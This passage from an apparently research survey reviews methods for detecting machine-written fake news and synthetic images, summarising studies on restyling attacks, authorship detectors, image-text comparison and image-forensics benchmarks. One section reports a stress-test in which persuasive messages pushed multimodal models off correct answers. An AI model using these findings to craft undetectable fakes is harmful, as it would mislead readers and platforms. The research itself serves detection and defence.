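All ten detectors caught at least 97.9% of the machine-written fakes but at most 78% of the human-written ones. RoBERTa-Large, which caught the most human-written fakes, labeled about three quarters of the true stories as fake after ChatGPT had reworded them. The results on PolitiFact++ followed the same pattern.

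The training data explain most of this. Every machine-written article in them was fake, so the rule "machine-written means fake" never produced an error during training. Su and colleagues checked whether style could make such a rule possible by counting features such as punctuation, word types and emotional words. Machine-written fakes differed from real news on these features more than human-written fakes did. The team then trained a simple statistical classifier on only the features that did not separate the two kinds of fake. It caught fewer machine-written fakes (86.5%, down from 95.8%) and more human-written ones (53.9%, up from 47.3%), but it also accepted fewer real articles.

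The proposed fix adds about 8,300 paraphrased real articles to the training data, so that both the real and fake examples include machine-written text. With this change, RoBERTa-Large correctly classified 90.7% of the paraphrased real articles in GossipCop++ as real, and the other detectors correctly classified between 89% and 95%. Their detection rate for human-written fakes also rose by 6 to 13 percentage points. On PolitiFact++, that rate fell by three points for one detector and rose for the others.

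The before-and-after comparison leaves out the machine-written fakes, and the detector may miss some of them once machine style no longer counts as evidence that an article is fake. ChatGPT also wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so the fix might work less well on text from another model.

### The same falsehoods in a machine's words

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, seem to have found the opposite, that machine-written falsehoods are harder to detect. They had ChatGPT paraphrase false articles written by people, rewrite them in a more serious tone, or write a full article from the opening sentences alone. They used zero-shot language models as detectors, and ten people recruited online judged samples of the same material. The table gives the share of false PolitiFact items that each identified as false.

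| Version of the false article | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, by a person | 40.7% | 48.6% | 62.6% |
| Paraphrased | 38.4% | 41.7% | 56.0% |
| Rewritten in a serious tone | 24.2% | 34.8% | 53.6% |
| Expanded from the opening | 21.4% | 22.0% | 41.6% |

Plain paraphrasing made little difference to how well people did, but lowered GPT-4's score by about seven points. The largest drop came from expansion, which changes the content as well as the style. A model given only the first few sentences has to invent the rest, so later details that showed the original was false may disappear.

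The effect also varied with the material. On GossipCop, GPT-4 caught 3.8% of the human-written items and 4.6% to 5.3% of the machine versions, so the rate for human-written items was already too low to fall much. Every item in the machine-written set was false, so the percentages measure only recall, and a detector more prone to label items false would have scored better on all four rows.

Training explains much of the disagreement with Su and colleagues. Their detectors were trained on thousands of labeled ChatGPT fakes, while the zero-shot models had seen no labeled examples. Both results are consistent with detectors that use style as evidence. The trained detectors treated machine style as a sign that an article was fake, while GPT-4 seems to have treated a calm, informative tone as a sign that it was real. GPT-5.1 did better on machine-written false articles, which suggests that newer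 models may be less easily misled by such a tone.

Some of the hardest items to detect involved no attempt to deceive. When Chen and Shu asked ChatGPT for a piece of news, it invented names, dates and quotations. People identified 9.6% of these articles as false, and GPT-4 identified 10%.

### Changing the tone and keeping the story

A cleaner way to measure how much a detector relies on style is to change an article's tone without changing its claims. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite the test articles from three collections, giving real news the tone of a tabloid and fake news the tone of a mainstream outlet. Because GPT-3.5 rewrote all the articles, a detector could not use signs of machine authorship to tell real from fake.

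The third collection, LUN, contrasts reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Each cell gives the macro-F1 before and after the restyling.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.70 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B, zero-shot | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.33 |
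| SheepDog | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.86 |

These collections have equal numbers of real and fake articles, so a detector that gave every article the same label would score 0.33. Llama 2 scored only 0.26 on GossipCop, which means the tone led it to the wrong answer more often than the right one. RoBERTa's score fell most on LUN, where satire and propaganda have distinctive styles that a detector can easily learn instead of learning anything about the claims.

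SheepDog is Wu and colleagues' remedy. For each training article, a language model writes one sober version and one sensational version. The detector, built on RoBERTa, gives a verdict on all three, and training minimizes the sum of three losses:

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr.

L_news is the usual cross-entropy loss on the original article. L_style is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the detector's predicted probabilities for the original and those for each of the two rewrites. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical, so L_style penalizes a detector whose prediction changes with the tone. L_attr trains the detector to predict why an article is fake. A language model picks the target reasons, such as a lack of credible sources, from a list.

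Nearly all of SheepDog's improvement over plain RoBERTa came from the rewrites. Without them, it scored 0.53 on the restyled LUN articles, about the same as RoBERTa. Removing the reasons instead lowered its score by only one point, to 0.85. GPT-3.5 had produced both the training rewrites and the test articles, which could have inflated SheepDog's scores. But when Llama 2 replaced GPT-3.5 in training, SheepDog still scored 0.81, 0.74 and 0.82 on the three restyled collections.

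### A large collection of machine-written news

MegaFake is an attempt to supply training data on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues fed human-written articles from GossipCop and PolitiFact to two language models, GLM and Llama, and asked for six kinds of text. Four count as fake:

- articles rewritten in a different tone
- true articles with altered details
- blends of a true article and a false one
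- stories written from a short message

The other two types, polished versions of true articles and summaries of pairs of true articles, count as legitimate. The collection has 129,085 fake texts and 41,706 legitimate ones. The paper describes these as the figures for each generator, but its breakdown by type shows that they are totals for both generators.

The first category has a problem with its labels. It includes both false articles made to sound sober and true articles made to sound emotional, with instructions to keep the meaning. Judging by the counts, about three quarters of the GossipCop items in this category began as true. A detector trained on them learns to label true stories as fake when they are told sensationally, which is the tendency SheepDog's training is meant to remove.

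Fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy. On the texts from GLM, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 56% zero-shot to 92% after training on 32,000 examples. On the texts from Llama, the same model's accuracy rose from 59% to 96%. Fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller model, reached 91% and 95%, respectively. GPT-4o, tested only zero-shot, scored 42% on both.

A score of 42% is worse than tossing a coin, which may be partly due to how the answers were scored. The published precision and recall on the GLM texts imply that about 74% of the test items were legitimate, but in the data about 74% of the GLM texts are fake. The paper may have swapped the names of the two classes. A swap would not harm the fine-tuned models, which learn whatever labels they are given, but it could cause a zero-shot model's right answers to be marked wrong. The gap between the two methods is therefore probably smaller than the reported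 scores suggest.

The transfer tests are more informative. Detectors trained on the GossipCop part of MegaFake classified 46% to 52% of the original human-written articles correctly, and those trained on the human-written articles classified 40% to 49% of the machine-written ones correctly. With PolitiFact, the fine-tuned language models reached about 60%, but only by giving nearly every article the same label. A detector that had learned something general about falsehood should have beaten chance in both directions. The mislabeled category probably made transfer harder, but the difference in style between human and machine writing would be enough to make it difficult anyway.

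### People against models

People who want to deceive can also edit, combine and select what a model writes. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest at Penn State University in which 110 people used tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot to write 252 fake news stories. Another 84 people, who could not use the internet, each judged 18 stories, half of them fake and half from outlets such as *The New York Times* and CNN. GPT-4o judged the same stories.

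People and GPT-4o each recognized about 60% of the fakes, but GPT-4o's success rate on real stories was 68% higher than people's in relative terms. Several factors could explain this lead. GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the stories or on reports of the same events. The judges knew that many of the stories would be fake and tended to call too many fake. The organizers had also chosen real stories that sounded unusual.

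All the real stories came with a picture, but only 63 of the 252 fakes did. Anyone who noticed this could also have treated a missing picture as a sign of a fake.

To see whether pictures helped, the researchers compared the 63 illustrated fakes with the 189 text-only ones. GPT-4o detected 59% of the text-only fakes. It detected 65% of the illustrated fakes when given the picture and text together, 59% when given the text first, and 52% when given the picture and headline first. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash detected 68% of the text-only fakes and between 62% and 70% of the illustrated ones. Pictures had no consistent effect, but the comparison is imperfect because the two groups contained different stories.

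Twelve of the illustrated fakes had AI-generated pictures, so apart from human editing, these posts were entirely machine-generated. Gemini, given both picture and text, caught 9 of these 12 and 31 of the 51 fakes with real photographs. A majority vote of the human judges caught 9 and 33, respectively. With only 12 stories, the true detection rate for a score of 9 could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. The contest also included no true stories with AI-generated pictures, so a judge could have called every story with a synthetic image fake without making a mistake. ChatGPT's prose was likewise a sign of a fake story in Su and colleagues' training data.

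The subject of a story affected detection more than its picture did. Among 24 text-only fakes about local events, human judges caught 16, Gemini 11, GPT-4o 7 and the small Llama 3.1 8B 4. GPT-4o did much better on world affairs, at 76%. Models probably have little training data about any one town, and judges from the same university may have known that some of the events had not happened. GPT-4o did better than people on stories that their creators had revised by hand, catching 10 of 13 while people caught 5.

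### Who wrote it, and whether it is true

A machine-authorship detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. A high estimate is evidence that a post is false only if machines write a larger share of false posts than of true ones. Suppose that 10% of posts are false, and that machines wrote 60% of the false posts and 20% of the true ones. Of 1,000 posts, machines would have written 60 false ones and 180 true ones. Knowing that a machine wrote a post would then raise the chance that it is false from 10% to 25%. If machines had also written 60% of the true posts, the chance would stay at 10%, even with a perfect authorship detector.

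People also seem to confuse whether a text is false with whether a machine wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognized 58.6% of false machine-written texts as machine-written, but only 44.6% of true ones. They were better at judging veracity, correctly classifying 75.1% of the false texts and 65.8% of the true ones. Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) could not reliably distinguish human from machine text for any of the six models tested.

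Authorship is sometimes the main question, as in astroturfing, where one group posts under many names to make an opinion look popular. The opinion need not be false, because the deception is about how many people hold it. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested authorship detectors with this threat in mind. They generated 505,159 English posts in the style of X on 11 contentious topics, such as climate change and Brexit. They used both standard models and models they had fine-tuned on human posts.

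Standard GPT-4o wrote longer posts than people do and used far more emojis. Fine-tuning almost eliminated these differences. The table shows detection accuracy for posts that GPT-4o wrote from a short description of a topic and a point of view. The tests of detection software used equal numbers of human and machine posts, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Standard GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
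|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on posts from the same generator | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| RoBERTa trained on posts from standard GPT-4o | 99.6% | 50.5% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The result in the first row requires training examples from the model that generated the posts. A platform would seldom have these if someone had fine-tuned the model privately. Without them, detection fell to chance. Training on posts from a similar model, a GPT-4o fine-tuned on fewer examples of the same kind, gave 69%. Many other detectors measure how probable each word is under a language model, and they also did badly without access to the exact generator.

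Detectors had already had trouble with longer texts from unknown generators. In *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on passages of about 120 tokens from 13 language models. Each detector averaged 94% on news from its own generator, and several worked on a larger version of the same model, but none worked on all 13. A detector trained on every generator except GPT-3 and GPT-4 was 43% accurate on news from GPT-4. New models appear every few months, so a detector in public use always faces text from some models it was not trained on.

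False alarms also do harm. Dawkins and colleagues point out that people often use language models to write clearly in a second language, and that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of human writers more than others. A platform that removed every post flagged as machine-written would silence some of these people, even if they had posted nothing false.

### A trace of the instruction

Machine-written fake news can contain traces that help detection even when a reader wouldn't notice them. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that a model had been told to deceive when it wrote a text. It compared real and fake articles, all written by language models, so authorship alone could not tell them apart.

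Their method, LIFE, gives a language model an instruction to produce fake news and then measures how probable the model finds each token of an existing article. For an article of N tokens, the average is

p̄ = −(1/N) Σ log p(w_i),

where p(w_i) is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. A low p̄ means that the model, under this instruction, could easily have written the article itself. Fake articles tended to have lower values than real ones.

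The difference was statistically significant for only 55% of 4,084 pairs of articles from GossipCop++. Many articles contain general sentences that would fit a true story or a false one, so LIFE focuses on the others. It removes one sentence at a time, measures how much a classifier's prediction changes, and keeps the sentences with the largest effect. In these sentences, the difference was significant for 72% of the pairs. For a smaller collection that mixed human and machine writing, the figures were 50% for whole articles and 63% for the selected sentences. LIFE then trains a neural network on the whole sequence of probabilities, which holds more information than the average. The paper reports that LIFE detects machine-written fakes better than earlier methods.

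Such a trace would reveal how someone obtained the text. It depends on someone having asked the model for fake news, but false articles can come about in other ways. In Chen and Shu's test, ChatGPT invented details when asked for ordinary news. A user who believes a rumor can also ask for a straightforward report of it. The report would be false, but there might be no deceptive instruction for LIFE to detect.

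### What the wording of the bridge post can reveal

The Aldermouth report is 25 words long, so an authorship detector has very little text to analyze. It might identify the output of a well-known chatbot, but if the text came from a privately fine-tuned model, its accuracy could be close to chance. Even a correct result would show only that a machine wrote the text, not whether the bridge had fallen.

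A veracity detector likewise gives the same score in both cases, so any firm verdict is wrong in one of them. A detector trained like Su and colleagues' unrepaired detectors would probably call the report fake because of its machine-like prose. That would be correct if the bridge were standing, but if it had collapsed, the detector would be labeling a true emergency report as fake while divers were still searching for the cars. SheepDog would give less weight to the calm tone, but nothing else in the 25 words shows whether the bridge is still standing.

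## Adding the image: what text-only methods miss and why a matching picture proves little

The Aldermouth post also has a picture. A text-only detector ignores it, so it misses any deception in the picture or in how the picture and the words fit together.

Guo, Ma and colleagues, in *Each Fake News is Fake in its Own Way*, sorted 2,004 false posts from Facebook, Twitter and Instagram by what was wrong with the image. Annotators read the fact-checkers' article on each post and chose one of five explanations:

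| What was wrong | Posts | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| The picture is real but shows a different event from the one described | 667 | The text reads far more into the picture than it shows |
| The picture is real but old | 475 | Damage from Turkey's earthquake of February 2023, presented as Morocco's of September 2023 |
| Someone fabricated or altered the picture | 434 | A synthetic photograph of Donald Trump in military service |
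| The picture contains only writing | 295 | A claim typed out and posted as an image |
| A person or thing in the text is missing from the picture | 133 | A post about a politician who isn't in the photograph |

The Moroccan earthquake did happen, so a text-only detector that accepts the post's words is right about them, even though the picture misleads. An altered photograph can also add a false claim that is absent from the text. When the claim is written inside the picture, the post's own text may be a single word such as "Unbelievable", which leaves the detector nothing to judge. NewsGuard's false front pages could spread this way. Software that transcribes text in images would recover such a claim, but detecting reused and altered photographs requires a model that can process the picture itself.

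### Turning the picture into words

One way to add the image while keeping a text model is to give the model a written description of the picture. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) tried this in *UNITE-FND* on 55,000 posts from Fakeddit, a collection of true and false Reddit posts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a multimodal model from Google, described each image, and a fine-tuned text classifier then used the description and the post's title to label the post true or fake.

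The team compared six prompts for the description. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest and the largest classifier with each:

| What the classifier received | TinyBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Title alone | 83.2% | 87.6% |
| Title and a list of objects | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| Title and a simple description | 85.2% | 92.1% |
| Title and a structured description | 87.4% | 92.5% |
| Title and a map of how the objects relate | 84.1% | 90.7% |
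| Title and a scene graph (objects, relations and image quality) | 85.1% | 92.2% |
| Title and a list of possible signs of manipulation | 81.9% | 87.9% |

Most of the score came from the title. The best description added four to five points and was only two sentences long, one on what the picture shows and one on its likely context. Fine-tuning DeBERTa on the title and description together cost less than two dollars, not counting the cost of Gemini's descriptions. The much larger Llama 3.2 Vision, which processed the pictures directly, scored 63.9%, but Mukherjee and Ghosh tested it without training it on Fakeddit.

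A description can keep the objects, the setting and any legible writing, but it often leaves out who is in the picture. In *SNIFFER*, Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that the multimodal model InstructBLIP referred to people in news pictures by a proper name in only 27% of cases and used a word such as "man" or "woman" in the rest.

A description also loses the faint regularities in texture and noise that detectors use to identify synthetic images. The prompt about manipulation asked Gemini to report odd lighting, perspective, edges and resolution. Its answers raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered TinyBERT's by 1.4. Mukherjee and Ghosh suggest that such flaws are hard to put into words a classifier can use, though Gemini may also have failed to notice them.

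For the bridge post, a good description would be "a broken bridge span over brown water, with police tape in the foreground". That description would also fit a photograph of a real collapse, so the classifier could no longer tell the two images apart. Fakeddit cannot show how much this loss matters, because its posts date from 2008 to 2019, before today's image generators existed.

### Comparing the picture with the text

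The other repair gives the picture and the text to one model, which compares them. The simplest comparison uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces from a text or an image. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(t, v) = (t · v) / (|t| |v|),

where t is the text's embedding, v is the image's, and |t| and |v| are their lengths. A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

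Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for how much a text or picture has to do with bridges, with damage and with anything else. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and most have no such simple meaning. In this example, the Aldermouth report is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the generated picture is (0.8, 0.6, 0). All the vectors here have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For the report and the picture, it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

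| Picture under the report | Embedding | Similarity | Disagreement, D = 1 − similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated photograph of a broken span | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Real phone photograph of the near end of the bridge, with a crowd at the cordon | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Photograph of a football match | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

A detector that flagged every post with D above 0.5 would catch the football picture but also flag the only real photograph of the scene.

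Scores for how well an image matches its text mostly reflect the subject matter. Ai and colleagues point out that models trained to match images with captions are weak on negation, on which property belongs to which object, and on spatial relations. A picture of a collapsed bridge may therefore score almost as well with "the bridge has not collapsed" as with "the bridge has collapsed".

Researchers developed these comparisons mainly to find out-of-context images. The standard test collection, *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021), pairs real captions from four news organizations with real photographs from other stories. Random pairs would have been too easy, because CLIP, a widely used image-text encoder from OpenAI, picked the true picture out of five 97% of the time when the other four were random. Luo and colleagues therefore used programs to find plausible wrong pictures,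 such as one of the same person on another occasion or one of a similar place. They then removed easy cases until CLIP preferred the wrong picture as often as the right one.

Each caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so a text-only detector can't do better than 50%. CLIP fine-tuned for the task reached 60% to 66% on the mixed set. Without web search, people did about as well on 200 of the pairs. They accepted 96% of the true pairs but caught only 35% of the mismatches. The task is hard partly because genuine news photographs often don't show everyone or everything the caption mentions.

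SNIFFER adds a web search to the comparison. Qi and colleagues started from InstructBLIP and trained it first on news pictures with captions, so that it would use names, and then on about 71,000 pairs, half of them mismatched. The finished system works in three steps:

1. The model compares the picture with the caption, aided by a list of people and things that a Google recognition tool found in the picture.
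2. A reverse image search finds web pages where the picture has appeared before, and a language model judges whether those pages support the caption.
3. The language model weighs both results and writes a verdict with an explanation.

Before this training, InstructBLIP detected only 4.6% of the mismatches in NewsCLIPpings, because it labeled nearly every pair a match. SNIFFER was 88.4% accurate overall. On a sample of 400 pairs, it scored 86.8%, compared with 75.5% for GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time.

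The search step alone was 84.5% accurate. It caught 93% of the mismatches but accepted only 76% of the true pairs, since the search often found nothing relevant even for genuine news. Adding the search step to the fully trained comparison raised accuracy by 0.2 points, partly because fewer than 60% of the pairs had any search results.

In a test of SNIFFER's explanations, ten people judged 20 mismatched image-text pairs. In 87% of the cases where they had first believed a pair, they changed their minds after reading the explanation. Every pair was false, so the test can't show whether a wrong explanation would have persuaded them as easily.

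### When a generator makes the picture from the text

All of these checks depend on people having to find real photographs for false stories. Existing photographs seldom fit a made-up event exactly, and the checks detect the mismatch. With an image generator, anyone can enter the false story as a prompt and get a picture that fits.

*Beyond Artificial Misalignment* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to earlier test collections. Many of them pair or alter items at random, which can put a caption about Biden performing at a concert under a picture of Trump giving a speech. People who want to deceive usually make the picture and caption agree, so the paper's own collection, SAMM, changes both together. About 80,000 items have a swapped face and a matching change of name, and 69,000 have a changed facial expression and matching words for the emotion. The pictures are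 edited photographs, not fully generated ones. To detect the changes, the paper's system also looks up stored pictures and facts about the celebrities named in the text.

The generated bridge post has no edited face to look up, and its disagreement D is only 0.04. With a weight λ_D of 2, Ai and colleagues' combined score would add 0.08 for disagreement to the generated post and 1.04 to an honest post with the real phone photograph. If everything else were equal, the honest post's odds of a "fake" verdict would be e^0.96, or about 2.6, times the generated post's odds.

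Converting the picture to words gives the same result, because the description mostly repeats the report. SNIFFER's comparison would find a match. Its reverse image search would find no earlier page because the picture is newly published, but the same would be true of a real photograph taken twenty minutes ago.

The encoder can also add to the problem. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested six models that rank pictures by how well they fit a caption. For each photograph in two collections of everyday scenes, they used Stable Diffusion XL to generate several pictures from the photograph's captions and kept the one most like the original. They then mixed the real and generated pictures and searched them using the captions.

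All six models tended to rank the generated picture above the real one, though to very different degrees. On one collection, FLAVA put the generated picture first for 61% of captions and the real one first for 9%. For ALIGN the figures were 42% and 36%, and for BEiT-3 both were 40%. But when people were asked which picture suited the caption better, they chose the real one 46% of the time and the generated one 14%, and otherwise called the two equal.

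Xu and colleagues traced the preference to a shift that generated pictures cause in the encoder's embeddings, in much the same direction whatever they depict. When they added that shift to the embeddings of real photographs, one of the models began to rank the real ones higher. Extra training that penalized the preference could remove it, but training on more generated pictures without the penalty made it worse. The results show that a high similarity score can partly reflect how the picture was made, but the study used one generator and no news photographs, so the size of the effect on current fake posts is unknown.

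Generated pictures can still contain mistakes that help expose them. The Aldermouth report doesn't describe how the bridge is built, so the generator had to invent those details. If the real Mill Street bridge is a stone arch and the picture shows steel girders, anyone from the town would notice. The picture might also show hills behind a town on a plain, or trees in full leaf in January. These details conflict with the real Aldermouth but not with the 25 words, so the similarity score stays high. Finding them takes knowledge of the place and the date. *MIC* (Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) tests this knowledge with AI-generated pictures that each contain one contextual error.

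Some generated pictures contradict their text, for example when the generator ignores part of a long prompt. If the report mentioned two cars in the water and the picture showed a bus, a careful comparison could find the conflict. *Fact or Fake?* (2026) argues for judging the claim that the image and text make together. But to do that, a model has to rely on what the picture shows even when the text describes something else.

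### Misleading text can override what the picture shows

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, measured how easily text can make a multimodal model change a correct answer to a wrong one. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about ordinary pictures and kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote messages in favor of a plausible wrong answer. One question was about the position of the highest bird in a picture. The bird was flying, and Gemini wrote messages arguing that it was sitting.

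The messages came in four styles. They repeated the false answer, argued for it from supposed visual details, claimed expert authority, or used emotional language. After a single message, average accuracy fell from 100% to about 52%. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Repetition | Argument | Authority | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 16.3% |
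| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 20.8% | 19.2% | 25.6% | 55.6% | 30.3% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.6% | 45.4% | 58.7% | 79.1% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% | 84.6% |

Bare repetition lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than any argument did. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it had written the messages, which may have affected its result. Larger models in the same family generally resisted the messages better. However, accuracy on the original task was a poor predictor of resistance. Qwen2.5-VL 3B answered 87% of the 2,000 questions correctly, about the same as GPT-4o. After four rounds of messages, it still gave the right answer to only 18% of the 920, compared with 67% for GPT-4o.

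Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the models to examine the picture carefully and answer only from what it shows. This raised the average accuracy of each of the four OpenAI and Google models by four to nine points, but GPT-4o mini still averaged only 23%.

The text of a news post usually puts less pressure on a model than these messages, because it describes a scene, while the messages were outright statements that the model's answer was wrong. The models were also tested with their reasoning mode switched off, and none is among the leading models of late 2026. The drop on ordinary posts could therefore be much smaller.

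SNIFFER's tests include a milder version of the same error on news. GPT-4V noticed that the man in one photograph was not the person the caption implied, but then identified him as someone else named in the caption, when he was neither. A model that infers what a picture shows from the accompanying text will find matches that don't exist, so it will miss even generated posts with visible mistakes.

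### What 3,375 experiments found about combining text and image

Many detectors train a classifier on both embeddings without explicitly comparing them. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, tested which parts of such a system matter. They built a detector from every combination of five image encoders, five text encoders, three classifiers and three ways of merging the two inputs, and did this for each of three collections, which gave 675 detectors. They kept the encoders fixed and trained only the classifiers. They tested each detector on its own collection, then without the image and without the text, and then on the other two collections, for 3,375 experiments in all.

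The choice of image encoder mattered most. It changed macro-precision, the precision averaged over the real and fake classes, by about 7.5 points, compared with 5.3 for the classifier and about 2 each for the text encoder and the merging method. SigLIP, an encoder trained on matched pictures and texts, did best at 79.2%, followed by CLIP at 77.4%. Early fusion, which joins the text and image embeddings into one list before any classification, was the best merging method. It averaged 76.0%, about two points more than combining the outputs of separate text and image classifiers.

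Taking away one of the inputs at test time showed how much the detectors relied on it:

| Collection | Loss without the image | Loss without the text |
|---|---|---|
| MiRAGeNews | 21.7 points | 6.5 points |
| MMFakeBench | 9.6 points | 6.6 points |
| VLDBench | 9.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Average | 13.4 points | 4.8 points |

These losses come from classifiers trained on both text and images, and a detector trained on text alone might have lost less. How much the text and images each contribute also depends on the collection. *NepOOC-M* (2026) reports that text alone was often enough on its Nepali-English collection of out-of-context images, largely because of how the collection was built. Luo and colleagues found an extreme case in an older collection whose makers had swapped names in the text. On one task, a model that used only the names chose the right article 96% of the time, while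 the original system, which also used the images, was right 76% of the time.

The high scores on MiRAGeNews probably have little to do with whether picture and text agree. Its fake items are AI-generated, and one of the best detectors on it was logistic regression with early fusion, at 91.6%. That classifier computes

w · [v; t] + b = w_v · v + w_t · t + b,

where v and t are the two embeddings, the w's are learned weights and b is a constant. It scores the image, scores the text and adds the results. No term depends on both, so a caption gains or loses the same amount whichever picture stands above it. The detector must have relied on features that separate AI-generated news from real news in each input alone, and these may be signs of generation more than of falsehood.

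Those features didn't carry over to other data. In all six transfers between collections, macro-precision was 8 to 36 points lower than that of detectors trained on the target collection. Early fusion still led, but by less than a point. Detectors trained on MiRAGeNews averaged about 88% accuracy on its own test items but only 45% on VLDBench.

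## Telling whether the picture is synthetic: multimodal models, trained detectors and provenance marks

The generated photograph of the Mill Street bridge matches the report, so comparing the two won't reveal that the photograph is synthetic. A checker can also examine the picture on its own by asking a multimodal model whether it looks real, running a synthetic-image detector that measures faint patterns in the pixels, or looking for a provenance mark that the generator left in the file.

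### Visible errors and hidden traces

A multimodal model mostly relies on the evidence an attentive person would use, such as a misspelled sign, shadows that fall in different directions or a railing that ends in midair. It can name the error so that a reader can look for it. The method works only if the generator has made a visible mistake, and newer generators make fewer. Faint patterns in the pixels may not help the model much, because its image encoder learned features that match captions, which rarely mention such patterns.

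Synthetic-image detectors learn from large collections of real and generated pictures. Some look for a texture that repeats every few pixels, which can appear because many generators work on a small, compressed version of the picture and enlarge it at the end. The Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, turns that repetition into distinct peaks. Others examine the noise. A camera's sensor adds random variation to every photograph, but a generator has no sensor, so the fine noise in its pictures tends to have different statistics.

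A detector can also test how well a diffusion model reconstructs the picture. The model turns the picture x into noise and back into a picture R(x), and the detector measures the error |x − R(x)|. Diffusion models tend to reproduce generated pictures more closely than they reproduce photographs, so a small error suggests the picture is synthetic.

Ordinary sharing can destroy these traces. Suppose the brightness along a row of pixels alternates between 101 and 99, a pattern that a detector could measure but is too faint to see. If a platform halves the picture's width by averaging neighboring pixels, every pair becomes 100 and the pattern is gone. Compression can also add patterns, which may lead the detector to classify a real photograph as synthetic.

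### Fake documents and screenshots

Garbled lettering used to be an easy way to recognize a generated picture, but GPT Image 2, an OpenAI image generator, can fill a page with legible text in a convincing layout. In *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to make 600 images that look like evidence: 100 each of news pages, official notices, app and website screens, certificates and receipts, charts and dashboards, and exam papers and transcripts. About half are in English and half in Chinese. Some look like clean screenshots, others like scans, faxes, cropped pictures or photographs of a screen.

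For comparison, the team collected 450 real images of the same kinds from the web. They tested 15 multimodal models and six trained detectors on both sets. Each multimodal model received only the image and an instruction to return a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasons. Twenty students also judged 100 images from each set, with five students per image.

The table shows some of the results. In the last column, the false positive rate may not exceed 5%.

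| Detector | AI-generated images flagged | Real images flagged | AI-generated images flagged under the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.3% | 2.2% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.7% | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0.0% |
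| Average of all 15 multimodal models | 31.2% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Hive (commercial detector) | 75.2% | 0.9% | 75.2% |
| AI or Not (commercial detector) | 53.7% | 6.7% | 50.4% |
| Sightengine (commercial detector) | 54.6% | 5.6% | 47.3% |
| AI-vs-Real (open detector) | 78.7% | 69.1% | 2.5% |
| Students, majority of five | 63.0% | 27.0% | not measured |

Llama 3.2 ranks highest in the first column, but it also misclassified four fifths of the real images as AI-generated. Grok 4.3 flagged real and generated images at almost the same rate, so its verdicts barely helped tell them apart. Opus 4.6 caught more fakes than the students did and raised far fewer false alarms (its false positive rate is 5.0% in the paper's text and 4.0% in the results table). Hive did better still, with false alarms on only about 4 of the 450 real images.

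Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 account for about four fifths of the 10.5% average, and the other 13 models average 2.5%.

Yang and colleagues also applied the 5% limit differently across models. They left a model's verdicts unchanged if its false positive rate was already 5% or lower. Otherwise, they raised the confidence needed for a "fake" verdict until the rate fell to 5% or less, and counted the fakes that the model still caught.

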